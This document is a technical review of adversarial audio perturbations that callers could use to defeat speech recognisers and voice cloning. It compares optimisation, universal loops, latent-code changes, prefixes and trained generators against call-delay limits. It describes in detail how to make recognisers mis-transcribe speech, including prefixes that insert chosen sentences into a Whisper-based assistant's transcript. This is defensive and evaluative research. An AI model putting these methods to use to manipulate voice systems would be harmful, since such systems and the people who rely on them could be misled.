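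The barrier limits the audio available to a method, but the method can still make inferences from the audio it already has. For instance, Xie and colleagues' own attack uses a language model to predict the next words.

More information ought to mean more damage, but the measured results do not follow that order. With one second of speech before the barrier, no computing delay and an SNR of 20 dB, the three regimes produced these error rates on Wav2Vec 2.0, which got 2.05% of the words wrong on clean speech:

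- **Full information:** 40 steps of PGD reached 17.0%.
- **No information:** a universal perturbation reached 17.4%.
- **Partial information:** Xie and colleagues' attack reached 35.6%.

PGD's 17.0% can't be the most that full information allows, although Xie and colleagues present PGD as a ceiling for gradient-based attacks. An attacker who knows the whole utterance can ignore most of it and choose the same perturbation as a less informed method, so the best fully informed perturbation must be at least as damaging as the best partly informed one. The low figure reflects this particular search. PGD raises the CTC loss, which is not the same as the number of wrong words, and it can stall at a poor solution.

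The three-second window also lowers the WER, which counts every word in the recording, including those outside the window. Chiquier and colleagues perturbed whole recordings and got 94.5% on the same family of recogniser. Their offline result is the better guide to what a caller loses by not knowing the upcoming speech.

Xie and colleagues also assume that the attacker can no longer hear clean speech once the perturbation starts to play, because the microphone picks up both together. That is probably too pessimistic. The device has a copy of the perturbation and could subtract most of it from the recording. Phones already do this with the sound of their own loudspeakers, according to ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. ETSI also warns that echo cancellation can clip the phone user's voice when both people talk at once, so an over-the-air device would still pick up speech, but imperfectly.

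A shorter computing delay can help a method that works from partial information, but not reliably. Cutting the delay in Xie and colleagues' attack from half a second to zero raised the word error rate from 16.3% to 35.6% after one second of speech, but only from 19.1% to 20.6% after four seconds. The actual delay on an A100 was 564 to 729 milliseconds, nearly all of it in the language model, so faster hardware or a smaller model would reduce it.

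### Holding speech back

An in-path device has another option, because it can delay the speech before sending it. If it holds the speech back by h samples, sample t does not leave the device until h samples later, and Gong and colleagues' constraint becomes

rₜ = g(x₁, …, xₜ₊h₋d₋₁)

Once the hold-back h exceeds the computing time d, the perturbation can depend on the sample it alters, and any further hold-back lets the device also use some of the audio that follows. With a hold-back of 200 milliseconds and a computing time of 50, the device can use almost 150 milliseconds of later audio. Cutting the computing time to 25 milliseconds raises that to almost 175.

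A faster processor therefore helps more in-path than over the air. An in-path system can use every millisecond saved to receive more of the upcoming speech or to shorten the delay for the listener. Over the air, the extra speed only makes the last usable sample more recent.

The device must also process speech as fast as it arrives. In a simple arrangement, it computes the perturbation for one block of speech while it collects the next. The first sample of each block is held back until the rest of the block arrives and the computing finishes. Because the computing can take no longer than the block lasts, it can use at most half of the hold-back. A hold-back of 200 milliseconds allows 100 milliseconds of computing on each 100-millisecond block.

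### How much delay a call can spare

*One-way transmission time* (2003), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives the usual limits for delay from one person's mouth to the other's ear. Most conversations feel immediate below 150 milliseconds, although delays of less than 100 milliseconds can affect some very interactive tasks. The recommended maximum for network planning is 400 milliseconds. ITU still lists this edition as in force.

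Between those limits, the acceptable delay depends largely on what callers expect. ITU considers about 225 milliseconds "quite satisfactory for the vast majority of users" on a call over 10,000 kilometres, but tells planners not to allow delays in the mid-200s on local calls. ITU also bases its quality estimates on a line with no echo or codec distortion, either of which makes the same delay less tolerable. The 400-millisecond limit covers only the network between the two users' equipment, so applying it to the whole path is somewhat stricter than ITU requires, but ITU (2003) notes that much lower delays can affect voice calls.

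An ordinary call uses up a good part of this time before anyone adds a perturbation. The first delay comes from the codec, which compresses speech for transmission. It has to collect a whole frame of audio before compressing it, and most codecs also wait for a small part of the next frame. The IETF, which writes internet standards, treats the sum of these two waits as the lowest end-to-end delay possible for a system using that codec.

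For AMR, long the standard codec for mobile calls, the total is 25 milliseconds, made up of a 20-millisecond frame and 5 milliseconds of look-ahead. Its successor, EVS, needs 32 milliseconds, which 3GPP's *4 General description of the coder* breaks down into a 20-millisecond frame, 8.75 milliseconds of look-ahead and 3.25 milliseconds of filtering. Opus, which many internet calling services use, allows frame lengths from 2.5 to 60 milliseconds, according to Valin, Maxwell and colleagues in *High-Quality, Low-Delay Music Coding in the Opus Codec*. With 20-millisecond frames in its speech mode, Opus needs 26.5 milliseconds.

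The network adds further delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, according to ITU planning figures, and queues at routers add more. Packets also arrive at irregular intervals, so the receiving device holds a short store of audio, called a jitter buffer, to even out the gaps. A buffer that can absorb 50 milliseconds of variation delays the speech by about 25 milliseconds on average. The sender cannot use this time to compute a perturbation, because the speech has already left the sender's device.

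ETSI sets limits for mobile phones by adding a phone's sending delay to its receiving delay. If both callers have the same model, the sum is the phones' share of the one-way delay. On 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi calls with AMR, ETSI wants it to be at most 150 milliseconds and forbids more than 190 under good network conditions:

| Part of the phones' delay | Target | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Codec frame and look-ahead | 25 ms | 25 ms |
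| Radio transmission | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Jitter buffer | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Everything else the manufacturer adds | 83 ms | 123 ms |
| Total | 150 ms | 190 ms |

Only the last item is flexible, and a perturbation would have to share it with functions such as noise reduction. ETSI concedes that on 3G calls this kind of processing may already keep a phone from reaching its target. But a manufacturer whose phone meets the 150-millisecond target could use another 40 milliseconds for a perturbation and stay within the maximum. For EVS, 3GPP's *7.11 Delay* sets the target at 157 milliseconds and the maximum at 197, which also leaves 40 milliseconds.

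A separate module that acts as an external microphone has less time. ETSI raises both delay limits by 20 milliseconds for a digital headset connection, but that extra time is meant for the connection itself.

### Twenty milliseconds, 200 milliseconds or a whole sentence

The next table adds three possible hold-backs to the delay of an ordinary call. The starting figures are ITU's estimates for internet calls and, for mobile calls, ETSI's limits plus 5 milliseconds for 1,000 kilometres of fibre. The mobile figures leave out routers and other network equipment, so real mobile calls would have longer delays.

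| Call | No hold-back | 20 ms | 200 ms | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, 5,000 km | up to 150 ms | 170 ms | 350 ms | 3.15 s |
| Mobile, phones at the target | 155 ms | 175 ms | 355 ms | 3.16 s |
| Mobile, phones at the maximum | 195 ms | 215 ms | 395 ms | 3.20 s |
| Internet, 10,000 km | 225 ms | 245 ms | 425 ms | 3.23 s |
| Internet, 27,500 km | just over 300 ms | 320 ms | 500 ms | 3.30 s |

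Only internet calls over shorter distances have a delay under 150 milliseconds, which leaves some time to hold the audio back. On other calls the delay is already noticeable, and each extra millisecond makes it slightly worse.

Few callers would notice a hold-back of 20 milliseconds, which is half the difference between ETSI's target and its maximum. Some of it might not lengthen the call's total delay, because the codec has to wait for a 20-millisecond frame anyway. Software inside the phone's own audio system could compute the perturbation once per frame and use that same wait. A program that passes audio to the calling application through a virtual microphone could not easily do this, because it doesn't control when the codec's frames begin.

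Optimisation does not fit into 20 milliseconds, however. At most half of the hold-back is available for computing, and a single PGD step on Wav2Vec 2.0 would take about 18 milliseconds by the estimate above. The device would also have received only a fragment of one speech sound by the time it had to produce its output. A method that works within this limit has to generate the output in a few milliseconds, without a search.

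At 200 milliseconds, about five PGD steps would fit, each working on roughly 100 milliseconds of new speech together with everything before it. That much new speech is often enough to identify the vowel or consonant the caller is saying, but seldom the whole word. PGD needs a transcript to push the recogniser away from, and the transcript of a block that ends mid-word is not yet settled. The recogniser may later use the rest of the sentence to repair a damaged syllable. Neither Chiquier and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested a search with a fraction of a second of look-ahead, so how much of the gap between 20.5% and 100.9% it would close is unknown.

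Holding speech back for 200 milliseconds raises the delay on most of the calls in the table to between 350 and 425 milliseconds. Poor reception can add more, since ETSI allows the phones alone to take up to 310 milliseconds when packets arrive very unevenly. If both callers protect their speech, each waits an extra 400 milliseconds for every reply. Some people might accept that for a sensitive conversation, but it would be hard to sell as a feature that is always on.

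Holding back a whole three-second sentence would give the search all of its audio. Ten steps of PGD would add only about 0.18 seconds to the wait, so faster hardware would hardly help. But the listener would hear everything more than three seconds late. The ITU counts 260 milliseconds for a trip via a high-orbit satellite, and accepts two such trips in a row only as an exception, for places that are hard to reach. Three seconds is nearly six times as long as both trips together. People would constantly interrupt each other or have to take turns, as on a two-way radio. In a voice message or a streamed lecture, nobody is waiting to reply, so the same delay would do little harm.

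## Can a perturbation be prepared before the call begins?

A perturbation prepared before the call needs no search during it and no hold-back. The difficulty is then in preparing it, because making a universal perturbation means finding one δ that works without knowing what the caller will say, or often who the caller will be.

### Training on many sentences at once

Per-utterance optimisation raises the loss on one recording. Training a universal perturbation raises the average loss over a large collection:

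maximise (1/N) · Σ L(xₙ + δ, yₙ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

Here x₁, …, x_N are recordings from many speakers, and yₙ is the correct transcript of xₙ. Each step works like a PGD step, except that the program averages the gradients over a batch of recordings before updating δ.

A call has no fixed length, so the usual solution is to train a short δ and play it in a loop. Mathov and colleagues trained a three-second perturbation on 2,500 recordings from LibriSpeech. They cropped each recording to nine seconds and covered it with three copies of δ, because perturbations trained with more than two repetitions kept working when looped over long speech. They went through the collection 100 times, so DeepSpeech processed 625 hours of audio. A Carlini–Wagner search of 5,000 iterations on a six-second sentence processes about eight hours. The universal perturbation takes far more computation,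 but the caller only has to do it once, before the first call.

A universal perturbation is weaker because it has to compromise between recordings, much as a perturbation weakens once the speech it was made for has passed. If the gradient at one sample is positive in 60% of the recordings and negative in 40%, with equal magnitude in all of them, that sample contributes on average only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times as much as it would if the sign could be set separately for each recording, as PGD does. As long as the changes are small enough for the damage to grow in proportion to amplitude, a universal perturbation would need five times the amplitude to do the same damage, which lowers the SNR by 14 dB.

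Mathov and colleagues measured how a perturbation's effect depends on its loudness. They added six perturbations, with amplitude limits from 70 to 400 on the 16-bit scale, to recorded debate speeches. DeepSpeech transcribed the speeches, and a commercial topic detector read the transcripts. With a limit of 150, the detector still found a correct topic in up to 30% of the speeches. With a limit of 200 it found one in up to 20%, and with 300 or more it found none. Random noise with the same limits had much less effect.

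### Playing the loop on a call

During the call, the device only has to read the next number from the stored loop and add it to the incoming sample. That is 16,000 additions a second, and a three-second loop takes up 96 kilobytes. The device already has each number when the matching speech arrives, so the algorithmic delay is zero. Jin and colleagues timed three universal perturbations of this kind on a laptop, and each added about 6 milliseconds.

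The work is light enough for a Teensy 3.2, the small microcontroller board that Mathov and colleagues turned into an external microphone. The speaker can also make the loop louder or quieter during the call, because multiplying it by a constant works about as well as training a new perturbation for the new limit. Mathov and colleagues suggest that a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact size.

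In a test of the whole system, the debate speeches were played through loudspeakers to the device's microphone and the result was sent over Skype. At the sending computer the SNR was 16.7 dB, so the perturbation had about twice the energy of one at 20 dB and would be easy to hear. On average, the detector still listed only 10% of the ten topics it had listed for the clean speech, compared with 36% to 38% for random noise of the same loudness. At the receiving computer, after Skype had compressed the audio, it still listed 20%. Zoom, Slack and Google Meet gave similar figures, from 18% to 23%.

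An eavesdropper needs only one correct topic, so Mathov and colleagues also counted the speeches that revealed at least one with high confidence. Averaged over ten speakers, the share was 6% at the sending end and 19% at the receiving end. Results varied widely between speakers. Three had no such speeches at either end, while another had five out of eight at the receiving end. Longer speeches were generally harder to protect, because more words had to be misrecognised.

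These results also depend on favourable assumptions. The perturbation came from the same recogniser that the imagined eavesdropper used, and Mathov and colleagues assumed, without a listening test, that the person at the other end could follow the speech through the noise. An eavesdropper may also learn to remove a repeating loop, because it doesn't change.

### When the perturbation and the speech are out of step

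A loop starts at an arbitrary moment relative to the words. Over the air, the attacker doesn't know when the victim will speak. Even an in-path device, which controls the playback exactly, cannot know which part of the loop the next word will meet. Training can allow for this by averaging over time offsets as well as recordings:

maximise the average, over n and τ, of L(xₙ + shift(δ, τ), yₙ)

Here τ is a random delay, with every delay equally likely. The perturbation δ therefore has to contain a sound that disrupts the model wherever it falls, because it can no longer rely on cancelling a particular cycle of a particular vowel.

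In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) made an early always-on perturbation this way. At each stage of training they rotated the loop by a random amount, wrapping its end round to its beginning. They also replaced the usual loss with one that makes all the units in the network respond strongly at once, which masks the differences between units that the network uses to tell words apart. When played in a real room against a spoken-command classifier, the perturbation caused errors 78% of the time, compared with 48% for random noise of the same size.

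In *AdvPulse* (2020), Li, Wu and colleagues tried to produce a chosen wrong answer with only half a second of sound. They trained the perturbation with random delays, varied in steps of a single sample, so that it captured general acoustic features of the target, such as the voice it was meant to imitate, and could work at any point in the speech. They also shaped it to resemble a bird, a car horn or a phone notification, and simulated the echoes of 218 measured room positions so that it would still work when played aloud.

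Half a second can be enough because both target systems extract features from every frame and combine them into a single answer, so disturbing a few frames can change the result. One system identified which of ten enrolled people was speaking, and the other recognised ten one-word commands. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues made the first system misidentify one speaker as another with 0.16 seconds of sound, which worked both in a pause and during a word. Through a loudspeaker, the half-second perturbations succeeded about 90% of the time indoors and 76% in a car.

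Those rates are little evidence that a prepared perturbation could protect a conversation. A transcript contains many words rather than a single label, and a half-second sound that spoils one word may leave the rest of the sentence intact. The perturbations were also less universal than the term suggests. Li and colleagues trained each one on a single person's utterances, or on recordings of a single command, to make the system mistake that person or command for a chosen other. Ten enrolled speakers give 90 pairs of original and target speaker, and an attacker would need the perturbation for the right pair. The training also required full access to the target system.

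PhyTalker, a system for attacking speaker recognisers, restores some of the fit between perturbation and speech. All the optimisation happens in advance, producing a dictionary of separate perturbations for fragments of individual speech sounds. While the person talks, the system only has to recognise the current sound and look up its entry. This takes much less computation than a search but brings back some algorithmic delay, because no system can tell an "s" from an "f" until part of it has been spoken. An in-path device could hold the audio back briefly to allow for this delay. Over the air, the perturbation would arrive after part of the sound had passed, which should matter less for a long vowel than for a "t".

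### Changing a compressed version of the speech

Adding δ to the waveform is cheap, but the listener hears it as noise. AudioShield, the system that Jin and colleagues built to protect callers from mass transcription, adds δ somewhere else. It passes the speech through an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder, E, compresses the speech into a set of numbers called a latent code, and the decoder, D, turns the code back into audio. AudioShield changes the code in between:

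x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

Because the decoder has learned to produce speech, a small change to the code tends to produce slightly altered speech, with less of the harsh noise that a waveform perturbation adds. The perturbation δ is fixed, as in the earlier designs, and AudioShield repeats it when the speech is longer.

Jin and colleagues trained δ on 500 short recordings, using one surrogate recogniser, DeepSpeech2, and two consumer graphics cards. They want only a useless transcript, but they train towards a specific wrong one, such as "open the door". A speech synthesiser first reads the phrase in several voices. The program weakens the latent code of each version as far as it can while the surrogate still transcribes the phrase correctly, and picks the version with the lowest loss as the starting point for δ. Training then lowers

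L(D(E(x) + δ + p), t) + λ · S(δ, z)

where t is the target phrase, z is the latent code of the synthesised phrase, and p is random noise that keeps δ from fitting the training recordings too closely. S is smaller when δ resembles z, and λ sets how much that counts. As in PGD, the program clips every number in δ to a limit after each step.

The S term pulls features of the spoken phrase into δ, and it improved transfer. Adding it raised AudioShield's success rate against the commercial recognisers of iFlytek and Alibaba from 55% to 80% and 81%, respectively. A recording counted as a success if its transcript had a character error rate of at least 50%.

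In the digital tests, which fed 2,000 protected recordings straight to the recognisers, AudioShield succeeded more than 75% of the time against all seven systems. They included four commercial services, OpenAI's Whisper and two recognisers built on large language models. Jin and colleagues had trained on none of them. They also tested three earlier universal perturbations that add noise to the waveform, from Neekhara and colleagues, from Zong and colleagues, and from a system called AdvDDoS:

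| Perturbation | Success on four commercial services | Listeners' rating, 1 to 5 | Latency in live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioShield | 78–91% | 2.91 | 409 ms |
| Neekhara and colleagues | 31–75% | 1.56 | 6 ms |
| Zong and colleagues | 50–63% | 1.16 | 7 ms |
| AdvDDoS | 19–64% | 1.44 | 6 ms |

The older perturbations were noisier and less reliable, as is usual when one perturbation has to work on every utterance. AudioShield is less noisy and more reliable, though its rating of 2.91 is still mediocre. Raising the limit on δ by a fifth lowered its predicted sound quality from 2.45 to 1.72, compared with 3.99 for clean speech. The 49 listeners rated how the recordings sounded but did not write down what they heard, so the ratings don't show how many words a person on the call would miss.

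The success rates in the table all come from perturbations trained towards "open the door", one of the better phrases. Across ten phrases, the success rate on iFlytek averaged 70.6%, and the lowest was 56%. AudioShield is meant to choose at random from a stock of perturbations made with different phrases, so the average is a better guide to what a caller would get. However, Jin and colleagues left out recordings for which a service returned nothing. Callers want an empty transcript, so the results probably understate the protection from both AudioShield and its noisier rivals.

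For the live test, a Bluetooth loudspeaker played ten recordings to a laptop half a metre away. The laptop processed the sound and passed it on through a virtual microphone, and the four commercial services transcribed the result. AudioShield succeeded in 35 of 40 cases (87.5%), compared with 28 for the best of the older perturbations. With only ten recordings, these figures are rough. In further tests in a bedroom, a meeting room and outdoors, with different speakers and receiving devices, successes ranged from two to ten out of ten. Over Zoom, the average success rate was 80%.

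Running the autoencoder took 409 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable for real-time use, but it alone exceeds the ITU's 400-millisecond limit for network planning. It would raise the delay on an ordinary internet call from 150 milliseconds to about 560. The 409 milliseconds covers only computing, so any time the encoder spends collecting audio first would add to the delay. A faster processor or a smaller network would help. Jin and colleagues compared four autoencoders. The one they chose took 876 milliseconds in that comparison, and the only faster one took 537 but produced much worse-sounding output.

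AudioShield had a 69% success rate over the air against three voice assistants, but a laptop played speech that AudioShield had already altered, so the test did not involve adding sound to a live voice in a room. Each of ten recordings got three attempts, and only the best one counted. The success rate also fell with distance, to 16 of 30 cases at half a metre, the largest distance tested.

### Patches for a single voice

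A perturbation can be weaker or quieter if it has to work for fewer people. Enkidu, Feng and colleagues' defence against voice cloning, makes one for each user and needs some of that user's recordings in advance. It works on the spectrogram, which shows how much energy the speech has at each frequency in each frame. The perturbation is a patch of numbers covering every frequency for 120 frames.

Training pushes the embedding of the altered speech away from that of the original, while a second loss term limits the audible change. A speaker recogniser supplies the embeddings, so Feng and colleagues need no access to the impostor's cloning model. During training, the program shifts the patch by random amounts and leaves out random frames so that the patch depends less on its exact position. In the main tests, the program trained the patch on 70 recordings of one speaker.

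To protect new speech, Enkidu converts it into a spectrogram, adds copies of the patch end to end, and converts the result back into sound. Feng and colleagues give a real-time factor of 0.004, or 20 milliseconds of computing for five seconds of speech. Elsewhere they report less than 0.0006 on a GPU and less than 0.001 on a CPU. All of these figures come from complete recordings. Feng and colleagues did not test Enkidu on a live stream, where it would also have to wait for each short frame to arrive.

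They measure how often a speaker recogniser refuses to match the cloned voice to the protected recording. They report an average of 87.67%, although their results for six cloning models average about 82%. They also measure how often the recogniser refuses to match the clone to the person's real voice, which matters more to a bank. That averaged about 69% and depended heavily on the recogniser. One rejected at least 90% of the clones from every cloning model, while another, the least accurate of the five on ordinary speech, never rejected more than 31%. The patches were tested on only about 30 recordings, all from the speaker they were trained on, so how well the method works for other voices is unknown.

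Even with one patch per person, a patch loud enough to protect the voice made speech less clear. In tests with one cloning model, the second measure averaged 70% at the default strength but only 23% at a quarter of that strength. But the default lowered a standard intelligibility score from 0.98 to 0.71, and turning the patch up further made the speech less clear without improving protection. Whisper transcribed the words perfectly at every setting, so Enkidu would not hide what a caller is saying.

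### A sound played before the speech

In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) put about a second of sound before the speech, without changing the speech. They train this prefix much like any other universal perturbation, by averaging the loss over many recordings, but each recording follows the prefix instead of overlapping with it, so the two don't need to be aligned sample by sample. During training they also insert up to two seconds of silence on either side of the prefix, so the speaker doesn't have to start straight after it.

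A sound that has already ended can affect how later words are transcribed. Many newer recognisers, such as Whisper, produce a transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before. The opening audio strongly influences the first pieces, and a mistake there can carry through to the rest. A prefix can also make the recogniser produce the marker that ends a transcript, so it transcribes none of the remaining speech. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier 0.64-second prefix that stopped Whisper's transcription in this way more than 97% of the time.

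Liu and colleagues first tested the three versions of GhostPrefix by digitally joining the prefix to recorded speech. One version inserts a chosen phrase at the start of an otherwise normal transcript, and it succeeded 97.6% of the time on average across 13 openly available models. Another replaces the whole transcript with a chosen sentence, and it succeeded 93.4% of the time on average. The third ruins the transcript, which is what a caller protecting a conversation would want, and it produced an average word error rate of 118%.

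The last two figures cover only the eight models that generate their transcripts piece by piece. The other five use CTC, which treats each frame's output separately, so a short sound mostly affects the transcript nearby. For those models, Liu and colleagues report results only for the version that inserts a phrase. The models transcribed the speech after the phrase with a WER of 1% to 4%, measured against their normal transcripts. A prefix would therefore give a caller little protection from a CTC recogniser.

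Played through a loudspeaker in an office, a flat and a car, the phrase-inserting version succeeded 91.5% of the time and the sentence-replacing version 89.5%. In the office and flat, the loudspeaker stood 10 to 20 centimetres from the recording laptop. Both versions also worked on five people talking spontaneously, with the prefix played as they began to speak or during a pause. Liu and colleagues did not test the transcript-ruining version over the air. They shaped the over-the-air prefixes to resemble a phone notification or a car horn, but listeners rated them 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real background sounds.

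Training each prefix took up to 75 passes through the recordings on one workstation graphics card, but playing it takes almost no computing. A caller's device could send it in the second before the caller starts talking. Timing is harder, because the prefix has to come near the start of whatever the recogniser processes. A recogniser that cuts a long call into segments starts afresh with each one, and the caller doesn't know where the cuts fall. Playing the prefix repeatedly might reach the start of most segments, but it would add a strange noise every few seconds.

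The caller would also need to know the recogniser. Liu and colleagues trained a separate prefix for every model and version, 29 in all, with full access to each model. In one demonstration, a prefix made for Whisper added a sentence to the transcript of a Whisper-based voice assistant, while Zoom's transcription service, running in the same room, transcribed only what the person had said. This suggests that a prefix made for one recogniser may have no effect on another. Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence that people would not notice the attack, but it is weaker evidence for that, because a second recogniser cannot stand in for a human listener.

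## Can a trained network replace the optimisation?

A perturbation prepared before a call is the same whatever the caller says. A single-pass generator also needs long preparation, but the trained network can then compute a perturbation for new speech. Ideally, this would give most of the strength of per-utterance optimisation at close to the speed of playing a stored loop.

### Paying for the search once

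Per-utterance optimisation starts from scratch with each recording, however many similar problems it has already solved. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes an alternative for problems that recur with small variations, which is to train a model to predict their solutions. The term "amortised" is borrowed from accounting because the computation used for training is spread over every later use. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) applied this approach to images, training networks to alter a picture slightly so that a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label.

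Let t be the wrong output wanted. Per-utterance optimisation takes one recording, x, and solves

minimise over δ: L(x + δ, t), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

A generator, G, has adjustable weights, θ (theta), and training searches over those instead:

minimise over θ: the average, over n, of L(xₙ + G(xₙ; θ), t) + β · ‖G(xₙ; θ)‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and β sets how heavily the loss penalises a loud perturbation. At each training step, the generator outputs a perturbation for every recording in a batch. The program adds these to the speech, runs the target system on the result, and works back from the loss through the target system and then the generator to find how θ should change. The target system's own weights stay fixed. After training, the device only computes δ = G(x; θ), which takes one forward pass and needs neither a gradient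 nor a copy of the target system.

In principle, the search should produce a stronger perturbation than the generator, because it can choose the best δ for each recording, while the generator must use the same weights for all of them. The generator should beat a universal perturbation, which is just the output of a generator that ignores its input. But both rankings assume that each method finds its best solution, and a search that stops early may do worse than a well-trained generator.

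*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained generator with iterative search on images. The generator, which refines its perturbation over four passes, made image-reading language models mistake one picture for another 54.9% of the time. A 300-step search from a random start succeeded 61.6% of the time, and a 50-step search from the generator's output succeeded 63.4% of the time. Starting from a generator's output might also help on a call, but only about five steps of PGD would fit into a 200-millisecond hold-back, and speech may behave differently from images.

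### FAPG, the early audio version

Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, applied the idea to audio with FAPG, the Fast Audio Adversarial Perturbation Generator. It uses Wave-U-Net, a network other researchers had designed to separate the sources in a sound mixture. Five blocks shorten the waveform in stages while extracting broader features, and five more lengthen it again. Shortcuts between the two halves preserve fine detail that the shortening would otherwise lose. The network outputs a perturbation as long as the speech.

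At the narrowest point of the network, the program inserts a block of learned numbers that represents the target wrong answer. For each training batch, the program picks a wrong answer at random and updates both the generator and that answer's block. A single 3.5-megabyte generator can therefore imitate any of the 109 speakers in the test collection, while separate generators for each speaker would take up 259 megabytes in total.

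Training ran for 10,000 steps of 100 clips each, so the target system processed a million clips. Judging by its running time, the PGD search in the same study used roughly 21 steps on a spoken command, so training took as many passes through the target system as about 48,000 PGD searches. Training would not be worthwhile for someone with a few recordings to alter, but as with a universal perturbation, it all happens before the first call.

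Once trained, the generator took 0.05 seconds per clip. On one-second recordings of ten spoken commands, FAPG made the recogniser output a chosen wrong command 97.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for PGD, which took 1.36 seconds. On a speaker recogniser, FAPG succeeded 98.4% of the time. The headline speed-up of 214 times is relative to Carlini–Wagner, which took 10.74 seconds on this second task for a 1.75-second clip. When Xie, Li and colleagues allowed every method only 0.065 seconds, enough for a single step of the searches, every search succeeded less than 15% of the time.

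The perturbations' peaks were about 30 dB below those of the speech, close to the average Carlini and Wagner reported for their first method. But choosing among ten commands is much easier than producing a chosen sentence.

Xie, Li and colleagues acknowledge that FAPG needs the entire input before it can start, which rules out live speech. They therefore built a universal version, UAPG, which feeds the trained generator a single list of numbers instead of the speech and adjusts that list until the output works on recordings in general. UAPG made the target systems recognise the chosen command 89.9% of the time and the chosen speaker 89.6% of the time. FAPG, which uses the actual recording, did only eight or nine percentage points better, perhaps because both target systems give a single answer for a short clip.

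A later generator compares well with iterative search even at similar loudness. *Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with one branch that produces noise and another that produces a mask, which concentrates the noise on the samples that most affect the speaker recogniser's decision. The generator made the recogniser mistake one speaker for a chosen other, out of 1,211, in 97.3% of attempts at an SNR of 39.1 dB, compared with 90.2% at 38.5 dB for a ten-step gradient search. Without the mask, the perturbation was louder and slightly less successful.

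### A generator inside an audio codec

Bhattacharya and colleagues moved the generator into a neural codec, which compresses and rebuilds sound much as AudioShield's autoencoder does. AudioShield adds the same change to every piece of speech, but the codec generator computes a new one for each clip, in three stages:

z = E(x)

δ_z = clip(G(z + e) + α · z, −2, 2)

x′ = D(clip(z + δ_z, −5, 5))

E and D are the frozen encoder and decoder of the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), which other researchers had already trained. The encoder reduces the number of time steps by a factor of about 320, so a one-second command becomes a latent code, z, of about 50 steps, each a list of numbers. The generator, G, is a small stack of convolutional layers, which combine each step with its neighbours. The numbers in e represent the wrong answer the attacker wants, either a command or another person's voice embedding,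 and α is a learned constant. The clipping keeps the values within a range the decoder can handle.

In normal use, a codec rounds its latent code to the nearest entries in a fixed list before sending it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Bhattacharya and colleagues skip it and pass the altered code straight to the decoder. The training gradient can then run from the target system back through the decoder to the generator. Their loss has three parts:

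L = L_wrong + λ₁ · L_margin + λ₂ · size of δ_z

For commands, L_wrong is the cross-entropy for the chosen wrong command. It does little to widen the lead once that command is narrowly ahead, so L_margin adds a penalty until the lead reaches a set size. If the required lead is 2 and the recogniser scores "stop" at 6 and "yes" at 5, the margin loss is 5 − 6 + 2 = 1, and it falls to zero only when "stop" leads by 2. For speaker verification, the same two terms move the embedding towards the chosen speaker and away from the real one.

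Bhattacharya and colleagues compared their generator with FAPG and with CGAN, which also alters the waveform but trains its generator against a second network:

| Task and result | FAPG | CGAN | Codec generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, any error | 82.1% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Commands, chosen error | 80.8% | 93.6% | 77.7% |
| Commands, computing time | 15.3 ms | 15.8 ms | 6.7 ms |
| Speaker verification, any error | 81.0% | training failed | 100% |
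| Speaker verification, chosen speaker | 78.4% | training failed | 99.8% |
| Speaker verification, computing time | 80 ms | training failed | 3.5 ms |

The codec generator was the fastest in every test. It was up to 24 times faster than earlier generators on speaker verification, but only 2.3 times faster than FAPG on commands. It was also the weakest of the three at producing a chosen command. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that a latent code is poorly suited to changing individual sounds within a one-second word, while a speaker's identity is present throughout the recording and is easier to shift.

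All of these results are white-box, with the same target system used in training and testing. Bhattacharya and colleagues left black-box transfer to future work, and none of their target systems transcribed sentences. Xie, Cullen and colleagues point out that few attacks on speech recognisers use a network that computes a perturbation for each utterance in one pass. The figures for commands and voices therefore may not apply to a caller who wants to make a transcript useless.

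Much of the codec generator's large lead over PGD probably comes from comparing it with a weak version of PGD. PGD produced a chosen command 12.6% of the time in these tests, but 96.0% in those of Xie, Li and colleagues. The earlier test allowed changes three times as large and about twice as many steps, and offered 10 commands instead of 35. The newer one also set PGD's step size equal to its limit, so a single step could move a sample from zero to the edge of its range, leaving no room for fine adjustment.

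### How loud were the changes?

Bhattacharya and colleagues criticise earlier generators for leaving audible artefacts, but they report no SNR, listening test or other measure of audibility for their own. Their loss penalises the size of the change to the latent code, which is a poor proxy for audibility because the decoder may turn one change into a barely different vowel and another of the same size into a loud buzz.

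This also makes the success rates hard to compare. FGSM and PGD could change each sample by at most 0.01, on a scale where the largest possible value is 1. The codec generator had no limit on how much it changed the waveform, so some of its success could come from a louder change. Even an unaltered latent code does not decode to exactly the original recording, and Bhattacharya and colleagues do not give error rates for speech that has only passed through the codec.

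An SNR figure would help, but it would not be enough to judge how noticeable the perturbation is. *V-Cloak* (Deng, Teng and colleagues, 2022) uses a single-pass generator to hide a speaker's identity from recognisers while keeping the voice familiar to people. Its average SNR was between 8.4 and 15.5 dB, depending on the setting. At 8.4 dB, the perturbation has about a seventh of the energy of the speech, far more than in Yao and colleagues' tests. Yet when 102 people compared V-Cloak's output with the original voice, most of their similarity ratings were between 7 and 10 out of 10. V-Cloak's loss penalises perturbation that the voice would not mask, so much of the added energy is hard to hear.

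### Seven milliseconds, after a one-second wait

The codec generator takes 6.7 milliseconds to process a one-second clip, but it cannot start until the whole clip is available. If a device cut a call into one-second clips and processed each in turn, the listener would hear everything 1.007 seconds late, on top of the call's ordinary delay.

On ten-second recordings of city scenes, the generator took 5.6 milliseconds, less than it needed for a one-second command. The real-time factor was therefore 0.00056 instead of 0.0067, but on a live stream the wait for a full clip would be ten times as long.

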